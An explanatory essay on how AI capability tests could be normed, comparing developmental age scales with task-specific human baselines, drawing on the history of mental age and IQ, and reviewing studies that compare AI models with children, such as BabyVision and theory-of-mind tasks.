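# Should AI capability tests be normed on child development or on people doing the same task?

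## What does it mean to norm a test, and what are the two proposals for AI?

Norming a test means giving it to a specified group of people and comparing every later score with theirs. Psychologists and schools have done this for more than a century. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) test their systems mostly on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, and they tend to publish the percentage a system got right. That percentage doesn't show how the system compares with people unless we also know how a particular group of people did on the same items. Evaluators have proposed two kinds of comparison. Some place a system on the scale of child development and report, for example, that it performs like a six-year-old. Others compare it with people whose experience with the task is known, such as beginners or people who do it for a living.

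MATH is a benchmark of problems from high-school mathematics competitions. When it came out in 2021, the best models solved about 5% of the problems, and by mid-2022 they solved 50%. A computer science PhD student who didn't particularly like mathematics scored 40%, according to *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening chapter of former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. The models' 50% would look like a fail on a school report, but it looks better next to that student's score, even though one unenthusiastic student is a very poor comparison group.

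GPQA, a set of very hard questions in biology, chemistry and physics, comes with better comparisons. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) gives a score of 88.4% for GPT-5 pro, the strongest version of the model it launched that August. Aschenbrenner says that PhDs from other sciences barely beat guessing on these questions, even after half an hour or more with Google, while PhDs in the right field get about 80%. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, by Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), puts the experts nearer 70%. So GPT-5 pro scored far above PhDs from other fields and roughly 8 or 18 points above the experts, depending on which expert figure one uses.

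### Relative and absolute standards

A raw score is the number or percentage of correct answers, such as 45 words out of 50 on a spelling test. To interpret it, testers compare it with the results of a norm group, such as a national sample of nine-year-olds. A percentile is the percentage of the norm group that scored below a given score, so a pupil at the 78th percentile outscored 78% of the sample.

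James Popham, a specialist in educational testing, gives an example in *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (2014), an article for the educators' association ASCD. A class has spent the year on 250 hard words, and a pupil spells 90% of the tested words correctly. That pupil could be at the 30th, 78th or 98th percentile, depending on how well the norm group spells. These are norm-referenced interpretations, which report a position among other test-takers. A criterion-referenced interpretation compares the score with a fixed description of the skills or knowledge being tested. In this example, the criterion-referenced interpretation is that the pupil has mastered 90% of the list, which is true however well the others spell.

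The psychologist Robert Glaser introduced the term "criterion-referenced" in 1963. During the Second World War he had tested trainees for bomber crews, where the armed forces had a limited number of places and needed to rank the applicants. In the late 1950s he took up programmed instruction, in which students learn in small steps and the designers revise the materials until nearly everyone succeeds. Because nearly everyone then scored near the top, comparing students with one another was useless, and Glaser concluded that teachers needed a different kind of measure. *Limited aspects of reality* (Fulcher and Svalberg, 2013) quotes the definition that criterion-referenced measures "depend upon an absolute standard of quality", while norm-referenced ones depend upon "a relative standard".

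Popham insists that the distinction applies to interpretations and never to tests. A school district can write a mathematics test to find out which skills its pupils have mastered, collect results for a few years, and then publish percentiles for the same test. Similarly, a benchmark's designers may have had experts in mind, but anyone can give it to a different group and make a different comparison.

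The meaning of an absolute standard is less clear. Glaser and a co-author, Klaus, had used the example of a machinist, who may be an apprentice, a journeyman or a master. A tester can list the tasks that a machinist at each level must be able to perform, then grade a newcomer against the list without testing any other machinist. But Livingston (1980), in *Comments on criterion-referenced testing*, found two ideas in Glaser's 1963 article, a description of behaviour and a minimum level of performance, and later writers relied on one or the other. Fulcher and Svalberg think that reducing "criterion" to a pass mark corrupts the idea, because it lets testers set a cut-off without working out what competent performance consists of.

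AI evaluation has a version of this problem. The *Assessment Glossary* from NCME, a professional body for educational measurement, gives "novice" to "expert" as typical labels for levels of achievement, but AI evaluators mostly use the same words for groups of people. "Expert-level" can therefore mean that a system scores as high as some sample of experts, or that it can do what a description requires of an expert. The first meaning depends on who was in the sample and the second on who wrote the description. People who use the phrase seldom specify which they mean.

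Norm-referenced readings also fail when a test is much too easy or much too hard for the norm group. In a ceiling effect, most of the group scores close to the maximum, as Glaser's programmed learners did, and the test cannot separate the good from the very good. A floor effect is the same problem at the low end of the scale. Two historians of quite different scientific ability would probably both guess on GPQA and get about the same score. Both effects depend on the group as well as the test, so GPQA can have a floor effect for historians and still rank physicists on the physics questions.

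### Child development or the same task

A developmental norm reports a score as the age or stage at which children typically reach it. To build one, an evaluator gives the test to children of several ages and calculates the average score at each age. Suppose eight-year-olds average 42 points, nine-year-olds 51 and ten-year-olds 60. A system that scores 60 then has an age equivalent of ten. "Mental age", from early intelligence testing, is the best-known case. Norms by age or school grade are ordinary, and National Academies Press' *Glossary* uses them as its example of norms. A percentile shows where a score falls within one chosen group, whereas an age equivalent shows which age group has that score as its average.

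Developmental norms are appealing partly because most people have a rough idea of what a six-year-old can do and what a six-year-old should not be left to do alone. They have no such intuition about a score of "88.4% on GPQA". Developmental norms could also provide a check on basic abilities. Many prominent benchmarks start at about the level of school examinations, and a system may do well on them while failing at things nobody tests in adults because nearly all adults can do them. Tests for young children cover more basic abilities, which is the reasoning behind comparisons such as BabyVision, a benchmark of elementary visual tasks.

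*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, recommends including tasks that people find easy and AI systems find hard, but it would compare systems with adults rather than children. It proposes testing a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education and reporting the percentage of that sample a system outperforms. Its reason for using adults is that real-world situations require knowledge and abilities that people typically develop fully only in adulthood, often through formal education.

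One proposal is to use a human baseline, meaning the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks an AI system is given. A task-specific baseline is narrower because it selects people for their relation to the task, which is meant to make the comparison relevant. For example, an employer who wants to know whether a system can draft contracts would naturally compare it with people who draft them, and knowing the age at which a child might first draft one would not help.

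The same holds for some risks. According to OpenAI's launch post for GPT-5, a model reaches the threshold for "High" capability in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. (OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 met the threshold, but applied the safeguards as a precaution.) Testing for this requires comparing what untrained people can do with the model to what they can do without it. Experts would be the wrong group, since they may not need the help.

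Task-specific baselines give up a single scale, so a result against lawyers can't be converted into a result against logistics planners. They also depend heavily on who is recruited, because "human-level" means performing as well as those particular people. Romero and colleagues complain that AI researchers often settle for whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators or crowdworkers.

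Both proposals are norm-referenced, at least in their usual form, but they use different norm groups. A task-specific baseline is closer to Glaser's other category, criterion-referenced testing, because evaluators often care about the task itself, and an evaluator who watches competent workers do it has partly worked out what competence requires. Fulcher and Svalberg make a similar allowance for human tests, where designers may study strong, borderline and weak performers to help define minimum competence, as long as the purpose is to define it and not to rank people.

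### The school ladder

Public discussion of AI already widely uses developmental language, usually by comparing models to students at successive stages of school. Aschenbrenner makes the most explicit comparison, equating GPT-2 (2019) with a "preschooler", GPT-3 (2020) with an "elementary schooler" and GPT-4 (2023) with a "smart high schooler".

Aschenbrenner compares GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-3 to an elementary school pupil based on what impressed people at the time, not on children's test scores. GPT-2 could string together a few plausible sentences, which would have been impressive in a preschooler, and GPT-3 could write simple poetry, correct grammar and do very basic arithmetic. But GPT-2 could also produce a semi-coherent paragraph on the American Civil War while barely managing to count to five, a combination not found in preschoolers. Only his comparison of GPT-4 to high school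 students rests on norms in the proper sense, because GPT-4 took the SAT and Advanced Placement exams, which American students take around the end of high school, and outscored most of them.

Aschenbrenner calls comparison with human intelligence "difficult and flawed" but uses it anyway. A child takes about thirteen years to get from preschool to the end of high school and the models took four, so he wrote that AI was progressing at "roughly 3x the pace of child development". He forecasts another jump of the same size by 2027, to models that can outperform PhDs and the best experts in a field. A critique in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls the high-schooler comparison the first "leap of faith" in the argument. I think that is a fair criticism of the unit of measurement. It weakens the forecast less, because the forecast rests mainly on trends in computing power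 and algorithms, and Aschenbrenner uses the school comparison to convey how big the next jump would be.

OpenAI claims a higher level in its launch post for GPT-5, where it promises "expert-level intelligence in everyone's hands" and says that using the model should feel like "chatting with a helpful friend with PhD‑level intelligence". The second phrase comes from a passage about making the model less flattering, which includes no test result to support it. According to the BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at the press briefing that GPT-3 "sort of felt to me like talking to a high school student", that GPT-4 felt like a college student, and that GPT-5 was the first to feel like a PhD-level expert. Fortune (2025) reports the last claim as "a PhD-level expert in any topic".

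| Model | Aschenbrenner (2024) | Altman (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | preschooler | (not mentioned) |
| GPT-3 | elementary schooler | high school student |
| GPT-4 | smart high schooler | college student |
| GPT-5 | (not yet released) | PhD-level expert |

The two ladders differ by at least a full stage of education on both of the models they have in common. They are based on impressions rather than actual norms, so there is no data to look up to see which one is right.

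A school ladder also mixes age with schooling. The bottom rungs mostly reflect age, because a preschooler differs from a ten-year-old in memory, attention and language as well as in lessons attended. Age no longer matters at the top. A forty-year-old electrician without a degree is not at an earlier stage of development than a twenty-eight-year-old physicist, and a PhD marks years of training in one narrow field. In the GPQA results, PhDs do well on questions in their own field but hardly better than chance on the rest, so nobody belongs to the norm group implied by "a PhD-level expert in any topic". The ladder therefore begins as a developmental norm and ends as something like a task-specific baseline with no task specified.

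OpenAI's post also contains a real comparison with people. On an internal benchmark of knowledge work covering more than 40 occupations, including law, logistics, sales and engineering, OpenAI reports that GPT-5 was "comparable to or better than experts in roughly half the cases". Unlike the line about the friend with a PhD, this claim specifies a kind of task, a group of people and a rate, so someone could check it.

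Imagine a system that scores 60 out of 100 on a test of written Korean. Adults six months into an evening course average 35, ten-year-olds at school in Seoul average 60, and professional translators average 90. A company selling the system to language learners could advertise that it beats novices, a hospital that needs its consent forms translated could object that it falls well short of experts, and a newspaper could report that it reads Korean like a ten-year-old. All three claims would be true. Which comparison should an evaluator make, and what can we conclude about the system from each?

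## Why did psychologists give up mental age?

When the newspaper reported that the system "reads Korean like a ten-year-old", it gave the system a mental age. Psychologists built the first widely used intelligence tests around that kind of score. Most psychologists later dropped it, mainly because average scores stop rising in the teens, so the scale doesn't extend into adulthood. But mental age also had faults that affect children's scores, and these matter more to anyone who wants to measure an AI system against child development.

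### From test items to ages

In October 1904 the French education minister appointed a commission on schooling for children who couldn't keep up in ordinary classes. Alfred Binet, a psychologist, and Théodore Simon, a physician, wanted to give such commissions a dependable way to identify these children, because doctors contradicted one another. *The Development of Intelligence in Children* (Binet and Simon, 1916), an English translation of their papers, cites a child who came to an asylum's colony with four certificates, each giving a different diagnosis.

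Binet and Simon ordered their 1905 tests from easy to hard but didn't assign them to ages. In 1908 they assigned each test to the age at which most children passed it. Three-year-olds could point to their nose and repeat two digits, seven-year-olds could copy a diamond, and ten-year-olds could name the months in order. They used the same pictures at three ages, because three-year-olds listed the objects in them, seven-year-olds described what was happening, and twelve-year-olds interpreted the scene. When Binet and Simon tried the scale on 203 Paris schoolchildren, 103 tested at their own age, 44 above it and 56 below.

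Binet and Simon needed a rule to turn a mixture of passes and failures into one age. A child received the highest age at which he failed no more than one test, plus a year for every five tests he passed beyond that level. In one of their examples, nine-year-old Jean fails two of the nine-year tests and two of the ten-year tests. He starts at eight and gains a year for his six passes above that level, which brings him to nine. They called the rule arbitrary and warned that with another rule "one would arrive at quite different results".

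### The intelligence quotient

Binet and Simon recorded a child's standing as a difference, such as −1 for a year behind. A year's delay is serious at three and minor at ten, so in 1912 the German psychologist William Stern proposed dividing mental age by actual age. Kovacs and Pléh (2023), in *William Stern*, quote his reason, which was that the quotient is "independent of the absolute magnitude of chronological age". Lewis Terman of Stanford University used the quotient in his American revision of the scale, the Stanford-Binet, and multiplied it by 100:

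IQ = 100 × mental age / chronological age

In *The Measurement of Intelligence*, Terman (1916) placed most children's items at the age where 60 to 70% of children passed them. He gave credit in months, two for each test passed at the lower levels. One of his sample children passes everything up to the six-year level, then five of the six tests for age seven, three for age eight, two for age nine and one for age ten, for a mental age of seven years and ten months (94 months). The same answers give an IQ of 98 if the child is exactly eight (96 months) and 121 if the child is six and a half (78 months).

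Terman assumed that intelligence, as far as his tests could measure it, stopped growing at about sixteen. An average 40-year-old would therefore have a mental age of sixteen and an IQ of 100 × 16 / 40 = 40. Terman classed nearly everyone below 70 or 75 as "feeble-minded". At sixty, the same person giving the same answers would have an IQ of 27.

Terman avoided this by counting everyone over sixteen as sixteen. An 18-year-old and a 60-year-old with a mental age of twelve then both get an IQ of 75. The scores look sensible again, but they no longer depend on an adult's actual age.

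He also needed room for adults who did better than average, so he added harder tests worth five or six months each, and admitted these values were "in a sense arbitrary". Together, the credits allow a mental age of nineteen and a half, which isn't the average of any age group. Binet and Simon had been more careful about extrapolation, writing that a pupil who passed all the thirteen-year tests might be well beyond thirteen, but that their tests could not show how far.

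### What Thurstone and Stern objected to

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone wanted to abandon mental age altogether. In *The Mental Age Concept* (1926), he pointed out that psychologists were using the term in two senses. A mental age of eight usually meant the average score of eight-year-olds, but it could also mean the score for which the average age of the children who got it was eight. The two definitions give different numbers unless age predicts score perfectly.

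For example, suppose a tester examines children whose average age is ten, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of two years. Suppose also that age and score have a correlation of 0.8, and that the average score at each age and the average age at each score both follow straight lines. Eight-year-olds are one standard deviation below the average age, so on average they score 0.8 standard deviations below the average score. The children who get exactly that score have an average age 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 standard deviations below ten, or about 8.7 years. The same score therefore gives a mental age of 8 under one definition and about 8.7 under the other.

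Thurstone argued that neither definition of mental age works for adults. If the average score stays the same from age 16 to 40, the usual definition gives that score a mental age of 16, 40 and every age in between. Under the other definition, its mental age is the average age of everyone who gets the score, perhaps 35, which changes with how many old people the tester recruits. Thurstone asked why anyone would twist a test score "into some sort of age" at all. He proposed instead giving a child's percentile among children of the same age, or the distance from their average in standard deviations. Testers could still use the tables to look up whether a bright eight-year-old matched the average ten-year-old.

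Years of mental age also aren't equal units. Binet and Simon expected a child to repeat three digits at four, five digits at seven and seven digits at twelve. The first two extra digits take three years and the next two take five. Stern accepted this in *The Theory of the Constancy of Intelligence* (1925), although his own quotient was based on mental age. He wrote that the steps are equal in calendar time, but that it is meaningless to ask whether a child's achievements change more from six to seven than from ten to eleven. For the same reason, "twice the mental age" doesn't mean twice the ability, and a rate of progress in mental years per calendar year is hard to interpret. Aschenbrenner's remark that AI was moving at about three times the pace of child development has this problem.

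### The same age by different routes

Two children can reach the same mental age by passing different items. Binet and Simon found that nine-year-olds all passed the easy tests and all failed the very hard ones, but on tests of middling difficulty, one child passed test A and failed test B while another did the reverse. Under Terman's placement rule, an average child should fail about a third of the items for his own age, but the rule doesn't specify which third.

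Children with the same mental age can differ in systematic ways. Binet and Simon showed their pictures to a boy of ten and a half whom they placed at the seven-year level. He listed objects, as much younger children do, but he listed far more of them, which they attributed to the larger vocabulary he had picked up by living longer. *Binet's Error* (Anderson, 2017) cites later research in which younger children with high IQs and older children with low IQs, matched on mental age, got the same total scores but had different strengths and weaknesses. Anderson's theory is that mental growth and differences between people of the same age depend on separate mechanisms, chiefly the control of thought for growth and processing speed for individual differences. That theory is contested, but the finding about matched children doesn't depend on it.

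Before they had an age scale, Binet and Simon saw the danger of equating a disabled person with a younger child. In a 1905 passage, reproduced on the website Classics in the History of Psychology, they discuss a severely disabled fifteen-year-old who is making his first attempts at speech, like a child of three. They say he "can not be completely likened to a three-year old child", because the younger child is developing normally and he is not.

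This objection applies to any total score, including the ones that replaced mental age. According to Kovacs and Pléh, Stern noted that two people with the same IQ usually have quite different profiles. Still, readers are more likely to make the mistake with "a mental age of eight" than with "the 30th percentile", because it makes them think of a whole child.

### The Army's thirteen-year-olds

During the First World War, the US Army tested about 1.7 million men. It scored the tests in points, which psychologists later converted into Stanford-Binet mental ages. The average for white recruits was about thirteen. Eugenicists took this as a sign of national decline, according to Stephen Jay Gould's summary in *Yerkes’ Army Intelligence Tests* on New Learning Online. Other writers gave slightly different ages. Lothrop Stoddard wrote in *The Revolt Against Civilization* that the average American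 had a mental age of "only about fourteen".

The journalist Walter Lippmann replied that October in the *New Republic* with *The Mental Age Of Americans* (Lippmann, 1922). He called the claim nonsense, like announcing that the average mile was three quarters of a mile long, because the average adult can't fall below the average adult. The Army data, which covered 1.7 million people, contradicted Terman's adult standard, which rested mainly on about 400 adults. Lippmann thought the sensible course was to correct the standard.

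He was right about the norm, though "nonsense" is a little too strong. The Army figure can also mean that the average recruit scored about as well as an average thirteen-year-old in Terman's Californian sample. That comparison is coherent, and it could be true if the conversion was sound. But it gives no reason to think that the recruits, many of whom had held jobs and supported families, were like thirteen-year-olds in other ways.

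Stoddard made a similar mistake about the top of the scale. Because 4.5% of the men received an A, he concluded that only 4.5% of Americans were talented. In a later article, reprinted in History Matters' *Debunking Intelligence Experts*, Lippmann explained that the Army had wanted about 5% of recruits for officer training. Its psychologists therefore set the time limits so that no more than 5% of an average group could finish. With longer limits, the Army could have had twice as many A men.

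### Deviation scores

David Wechsler, a psychologist at Bellevue Hospital in New York, published an adult test in 1939 that compared people with others of about their own age, much as Thurstone had proposed. In the form now standard, the score is

deviation IQ = 100 + 15z

where z is the person's score minus the average for their age group, divided by that group's standard deviation. Suppose 40-year-olds average 50 points with a standard deviation of 10. A 40-year-old with 58 points has z = 0.8 and an IQ of 112, which is higher than about 79% of people that age. A 40-year-old with 50 points gets 100, where the old formula gave 40. The Stanford-Binet kept the ratio until its 1960 revision.

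Deviation scores hide growth. A child who scores 100 at six and again at twelve has still learned a great deal in between. Deviation scores also require the tester to know which age group a person belongs to. That is easy with people, but an AI system has no age group, so an evaluator who borrows Wechsler's formula still has to decide whose average to use.

### Why norms expire

The average itself changes over time. In *The Mean IQ of Americans* (1984), the political scientist James Flynn collected 73 studies in which nearly 7,500 people in total had each taken two intelligence tests with norms from different years. They tended to score higher against the older norms, which meant the older norm groups had done worse. Flynn put the American gain at 13.8 points between 1932 and 1978, or about 0.3 points a year. In *Massive IQ Gains in 14 Nations* (1987), he found rises of 5 to 25 points in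 a single generation, including about 20 points among young Dutch men between 1952 and 1982.

Suppose a publisher norms a test in 1980 and the average is 50 points with a standard deviation of 10. By 2000 the average has risen to 54. Someone who scores 50 in 2000 gets an IQ of 100 on the old norms. On new norms the same score is 0.4 standard deviations below average, which gives an IQ of 94. Six points make little difference in the middle of the range, but they can determine whether someone near 70 receives a diagnosis of intellectual disability. Age equivalents also become outdated, because the average score of ten-year-olds in one decade may be the average score of nine-year-olds twenty years later.

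Flynn doubted that the Dutch had really become so much more intelligent, since nobody had noticed a large increase in the number of geniuses. He concluded that the tests measured something only weakly connected to intelligence. Even if that conclusion goes too far, a test norm should state when its data were collected.

### Do children develop in stages?

A developmental norm would be on firmer ground if children's abilities arrived together. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who had worked on reasoning tests in Paris with Simon's support, thought that to a large extent they did. He was more interested in children's wrong answers than in their totals, and he described four stages:

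| Stage | Approximate age | Typical thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Sensorimotor | birth to 2 | learns through perception and action |
| Preoperational | 2 to 7 | uses words and images, but appearances easily mislead |
| Concrete operational | 7 to 11 | reasons logically about actual objects |
| Formal operational | from about 11 | reasons about abstractions and hypotheses |

Piaget's best-known tasks test conservation, the understanding that a quantity stays the same when only its appearance changes. An adult pours water from a wide glass into a tall, narrow one and asks whether the amount is still the same. Children in the preoperational stage tend to say there is now more, because the water is higher.

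Children learn to solve different conservation problems at different ages, which they shouldn't if a new logical structure appears at about seven. They typically understand at about six that spreading out a row of counters doesn't change the number, at seven or eight that reshaping a ball of clay doesn't change the amount of clay, at nine or ten that it doesn't change the weight, and at eleven or twelve that it doesn't change the volume. Piaget knew about these gaps and called them *décalages*, but the term didn't explain them. The wording and setting matter too. James McGarrigle and Margaret Donaldson found in the 1970s that many more young children gave the right answer about the counters when a "naughty" teddy bear disturbed the row than when the experimenter rearranged it. Perhaps the children had taken the adult's deliberate action as a hint that the answer ought to change.

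Robert Siegler, an American psychologist, gave a different account in *Emerging Minds* (1996). In his overlapping-waves theory, a child uses several strategies for the same kind of problem during the same period. A six-year-old asked to add 3 and 9 may count up from one, start at nine and count three more, or remember the answer, and may use a different strategy the next day. With experience, the child uses the better strategies more and the weaker ones less, a change that often takes years.

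On this account, "children can add at six" means that their success rate at addition, which rises with age, crosses some threshold at six. Terman used a threshold of 60 to 70%, and a stricter one would have put the same items at older ages. Stages remain a useful rough guide to the order in which abilities tend to develop, but they don't justify inferring all of a child's abilities from one age-equivalent score. Making that inference about anything other than a child needs even more support, including evidence that the test measures the same thing in that group as in children (measurement invariance).

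### What testers do now

The 2014 *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by the American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education, requires norms to refer to clearly described populations. These should include the people with whom users will ordinarily want to compare a test-taker. Reports on norming must give the sampling method, the participation rate, any weighting and the dates of testing. As long as a test remains in print, a publisher that supplies norms must renew them often enough to keep interpretations accurate. A standard like Terman's, which used a few hundred adults to represent a whole country, would have trouble meeting these requirements.

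Many tests for children still include tables of age equivalents. Clinical guidance generally recommends using standard scores (such as deviation IQs) or percentiles, and not diagnosing a delay from an age equivalent alone, because an age equivalent can make a normal score sound alarming. In the earlier example, eight-year-olds average 42 points and nine-year-olds average 51, so a nine-year-old with 42 points has an age equivalent of eight and seems "a year behind". If the standard deviation for nine-year-olds is 15 points, this child's standard score is 91, at about the 27th percentile, which is well within the normal range.

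People still use age equivalents because they are easy to understand. A parent may get little from "a standard score of 55", but "he follows instructions about as well as a three-year-old" can help the parent judge how long instructions should be. Henry Goddard, who ran the research laboratory at a New Jersey institution for disabled children, first thought Binet and Simon's age scale "too easy, too simple" to be true. When he tried it, he found that its results agreed with what the staff already knew about the children.

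There are also technical reasons to keep age equivalents. Standard scores have a floor, and a severely disabled child may stay on it for years while slowly learning to talk. An age equivalent that moves from eighteen months to two years at least records the change. Deviation scores also need local norms, which many countries don't have. *Agreement between clinicians' and care givers' assessment of intelligence in Nigerian children*, a 2009 study of children with intellectual disability, proposes the old ratio IQ as a workable substitute where no standardized deviation test exists.

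## What have comparisons between AI systems and children found?

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing proposed building a machine with something like a child's mind and then teaching it, because an adult mind seemed too hard to program directly. He guessed that a child's brain had "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". To test a machine, though, he preferred a conversation in which a judge tries to tell it from a person. Since then, researchers have given machines many tests written for children. The results depend heavily on which children the machines are compared with, and on whether those children answered the same questions.

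### A four-year-old's verbal IQ

In 2013 Stellan Ohlsson, Robert Sloan and colleagues at the University of Illinois at Chicago gave the verbal part of a Wechsler test for preschool children to ConceptNet 4, a database of everyday facts developed at MIT. They wrote short programs that turned each question into a database query. Since a database has no age, they scored its answers against the norms for children of different ages. Its verbal IQ was average for a four-year-old but poor for a seven-year-old.

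ConceptNet did well on vocabulary and on finding what two things have in common, and very badly on "why" questions. One item gave three clues to an animal: the male has a mane, it lives in Africa, and it is a big yellowish-brown cat. ConceptNet's top five answers were dog, farm, creature, home and cat. Sloan said that if a child's scores were this uneven, it might be a sign that something was wrong.

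In 2018 DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced its Machine Common Sense programme, part of which was designed to compare AI systems with much younger children. DARPA asked teams to build systems that learn from experience and to check them against milestones from the first 18 months of life, such as knowing that a hidden object still exists. Infants can't answer questions, so psychologists measure how long they look at an event. They tend to look longer at something they didn't expect, such as a ball passing through a wall. The equivalent measure for a machine is how far an event differs from what the machine predicted.

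Gala Stojnić, Moira Dillon and colleagues used this method in *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* (2023) to show infants and neural networks the same animations of simple shapes that moved as if they had goals. Eleven-month-olds expected a shape to keep going for the same object even after the object had moved, and to take an efficient route. The neural networks did not share these expectations. The study covers only a few expectations at one age, but it compares both groups on the same material, unlike many better-known comparisons.

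### Stories about mistaken beliefs

Psychologists test whether a child understands other people's beliefs with stories like this one. A bag is full of popcorn, but its label says "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen inside the bag, reads the label. The child is then asked what Sam thinks is in the bag. Most three-year-olds say popcorn, because that is what the bag contains. Most children start to give the right answer, chocolate, at about four or five.

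In February 2023 Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, posted a preprint reporting that a November 2022 version of GPT-3 solved 93% of such tasks, about as many as nine-year-olds. Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, replied within weeks with *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. He made small changes to the stories that should have reversed the answer. For example, when the bag was transparent, Sam could see the popcorn, but the model still answered that Sam expected chocolate. Ullman argued that failures like this should count for more than a high average score.

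Natalie Shapira, Vered Shwartz and colleagues reached a similar view in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2023), after trying 15 models on six sets of tasks. The models had some ability, but it was fragile, and the researchers thought much of it came from superficial patterns in the text. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was really watching the questioner's face.)

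The version that Kosinski published in the journal PNAS in October 2024 used a much stricter test. Each of its 40 tasks consisted of eight stories, and a model got credit only if it answered all eight correctly. Some stories were controls in which the character knew the truth, so a model that always predicted a mistaken belief would fail. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, which Kosinski compared to the performance of six-year-olds. The GPT-3 version that had matched nine-year-olds in the preprint solved 20%.

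The eight-out-of-eight rule makes these percentages hard to compare with those from other studies. If the eight answers were independent, a model that solved 75% of the tasks would get about 96% of single stories right, since the eighth root of 0.75 is about 0.96. A model that solved 20% would get about 82% right. GPT-4's result holds up fairly well against Ullman's objection, because the controls test for the kind of error he found. The comparison with six-year-olds has much weaker support, because none of them took Kosinski's test. Their figure came from earlier studies, in which children heard other stories under other scoring rules.

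### BabyVision

By the start of 2026, the best AI models did very well on university-level questions that included pictures. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.8% on MMMU, a large set of such questions. In *Baby Vision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) suspected that such scores came largely from knowledge and language, and that the models were much worse at seeing. They built BabyVision, a vision test that relies on language as little as possible.

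They took the types of task from textbooks for children under 12 and from standard tests of visual development. They chose about 100 example images, searched the web for similar ones, and cut roughly 4,000 candidates down to 388 questions. Two experts had to agree on every answer. The tasks fall into four groups: telling similar shapes apart, following lines and paths, understanding three-dimensional objects, and continuing visual patterns. In one task, three tangled lines lead from a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins, and the test-taker has to work out which bin each item leads to.

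Sixteen adults, all with at least a bachelor's degree, took the whole test and averaged 94.1%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 49.7%, compared with 34.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 14.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. When counting stacked blocks, some hidden behind others, the adults made no mistakes, while the best model scored 20.5%. On one kind of line-following task, Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.3% and GPT-5.2 scored 55.6%, while most other models scored close to zero.

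Chen and colleagues think the models fail because they turn pictures into words too early. A person follows a line by keeping their eyes on it, while a model describes the route ("curves down", "continues along the bottom") and tends to switch lines where two of them cross. The researchers also let image-generating models draw their answers, as a child might trace a maze with a pencil. The best scored 18.3% on a version of the test adapted for drawing, and none solved any of the mazes.

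Not all of the 388 questions are easy. The adults, who were graduates, scored only 80% on finding identical figures and 78% on unfolding a cube. These two tasks probably test patience and care as well as basic vision.

### Twenty questions and eighty children

Chen and colleagues gave only 20 of the 388 questions to children. They tested 20 children at each of four ages (3, 6, 10 and 12), all from one school, and allowed 45 minutes. On these 20 questions, Gemini 3 Pro was the only model that consistently beat the three-year-olds, and it scored about 20 percentage points below the six-year-olds. The abstract puts Gemini's 49.7% on the full test next to the comparison with six-year-olds, so a hurried reader could easily think that the six-year-olds had taken the full test.

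On a 20-question test, 20 points is four questions. Suppose a model can answer half of all questions of this kind. Its score on 20 of them will depend partly on which 20 it gets, and the standard error, which measures how much the score typically varies for this reason, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 20) ≈ 0.11, or 11 percentage points.

A model whose true score is 50% could easily score 40% or 60%, and about one time in twenty it would score below 28% or above 72%. The gap between the model and the six-year-olds is less than two standard errors. Averaging three attempts, as Chen and colleagues did, reduces the effect of lapses in the model's answers but not the error that comes from the choice of questions.

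The children's average is also uncertain. If individual six-year-olds vary by about 15 points, the average of 20 of them has a standard error of about 3 points. Using more questions would therefore have helped much more than testing more children. With 100 questions, the model's standard error would drop to 5 points. With all 388 it is about 2.5 points, so the 44-point gap between Gemini and the adults is far too large to be due to chance in which questions were included.

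Gemini and the children were given the same 20 questions, which makes the comparison somewhat fairer because a hard selection lowers everyone's score. But this helps only to the extent that the same questions are hard for both, and Chen and colleagues' own explanation is that models do badly on things people find easy.

The three-year-olds must have missed at least about a fifth of the questions, and probably many more, although the paper describes the tasks as ones that "humans, even 3-year-olds, can solve effortlessly". If Gemini was about 20 points behind the six-year-olds, it can't have scored much above 80%, and the three-year-olds scored lower than Gemini. The questions in the full test average 26 words, so someone presumably had to read them aloud to the youngest children, and a three-year-old who gets one wrong may have misunderstood the question or lost interest.

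I trust the order of the results more than the ages. The best model of January 2026 was probably worse than a typical six-year-old at puzzles like these, and the other models were worse still. To support a claim such as "Gemini sees like a four-year-old", a study would need many more questions and children from more than one school.

### The same test ten months later

Later in 2026, two research groups gave BabyVision questions to newer models and found that the scores depended strongly on how the models received the pictures.

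In *ResVision*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested four models released that year by Chinese developers. Models of this type cut a picture into small patches and convert each patch into a string of numbers, which can lose fine detail inside the patch. The researchers wrote a program that estimates how much fine detail a picture contains and enlarges the picture accordingly, which spreads the detail over more patches. They also let the models request close-ups of parts of the picture, and returned each close-up with the whole image so that the model could place it within the picture. They did not retrain the models, and enlarging a picture adds no information to it.

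| Model | Original picture (%) | Resized (%) | Resized, with close-ups (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 55 | 74 | 81 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 47 | 71 | 78 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40 | 60 | 68 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 34 | 48 | 59 |
| Average | 44 | 63 | 72 |

Resizing alone raised the average by 19 points, about as much as the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and the six-year-olds on the short test. Resizing and close-ups together raised it by 27 points. Scores also depend on how long a model is allowed to think. With resizing and close-ups, Kimi K3 scored 58% at its lowest reasoning setting and 81% at its highest.

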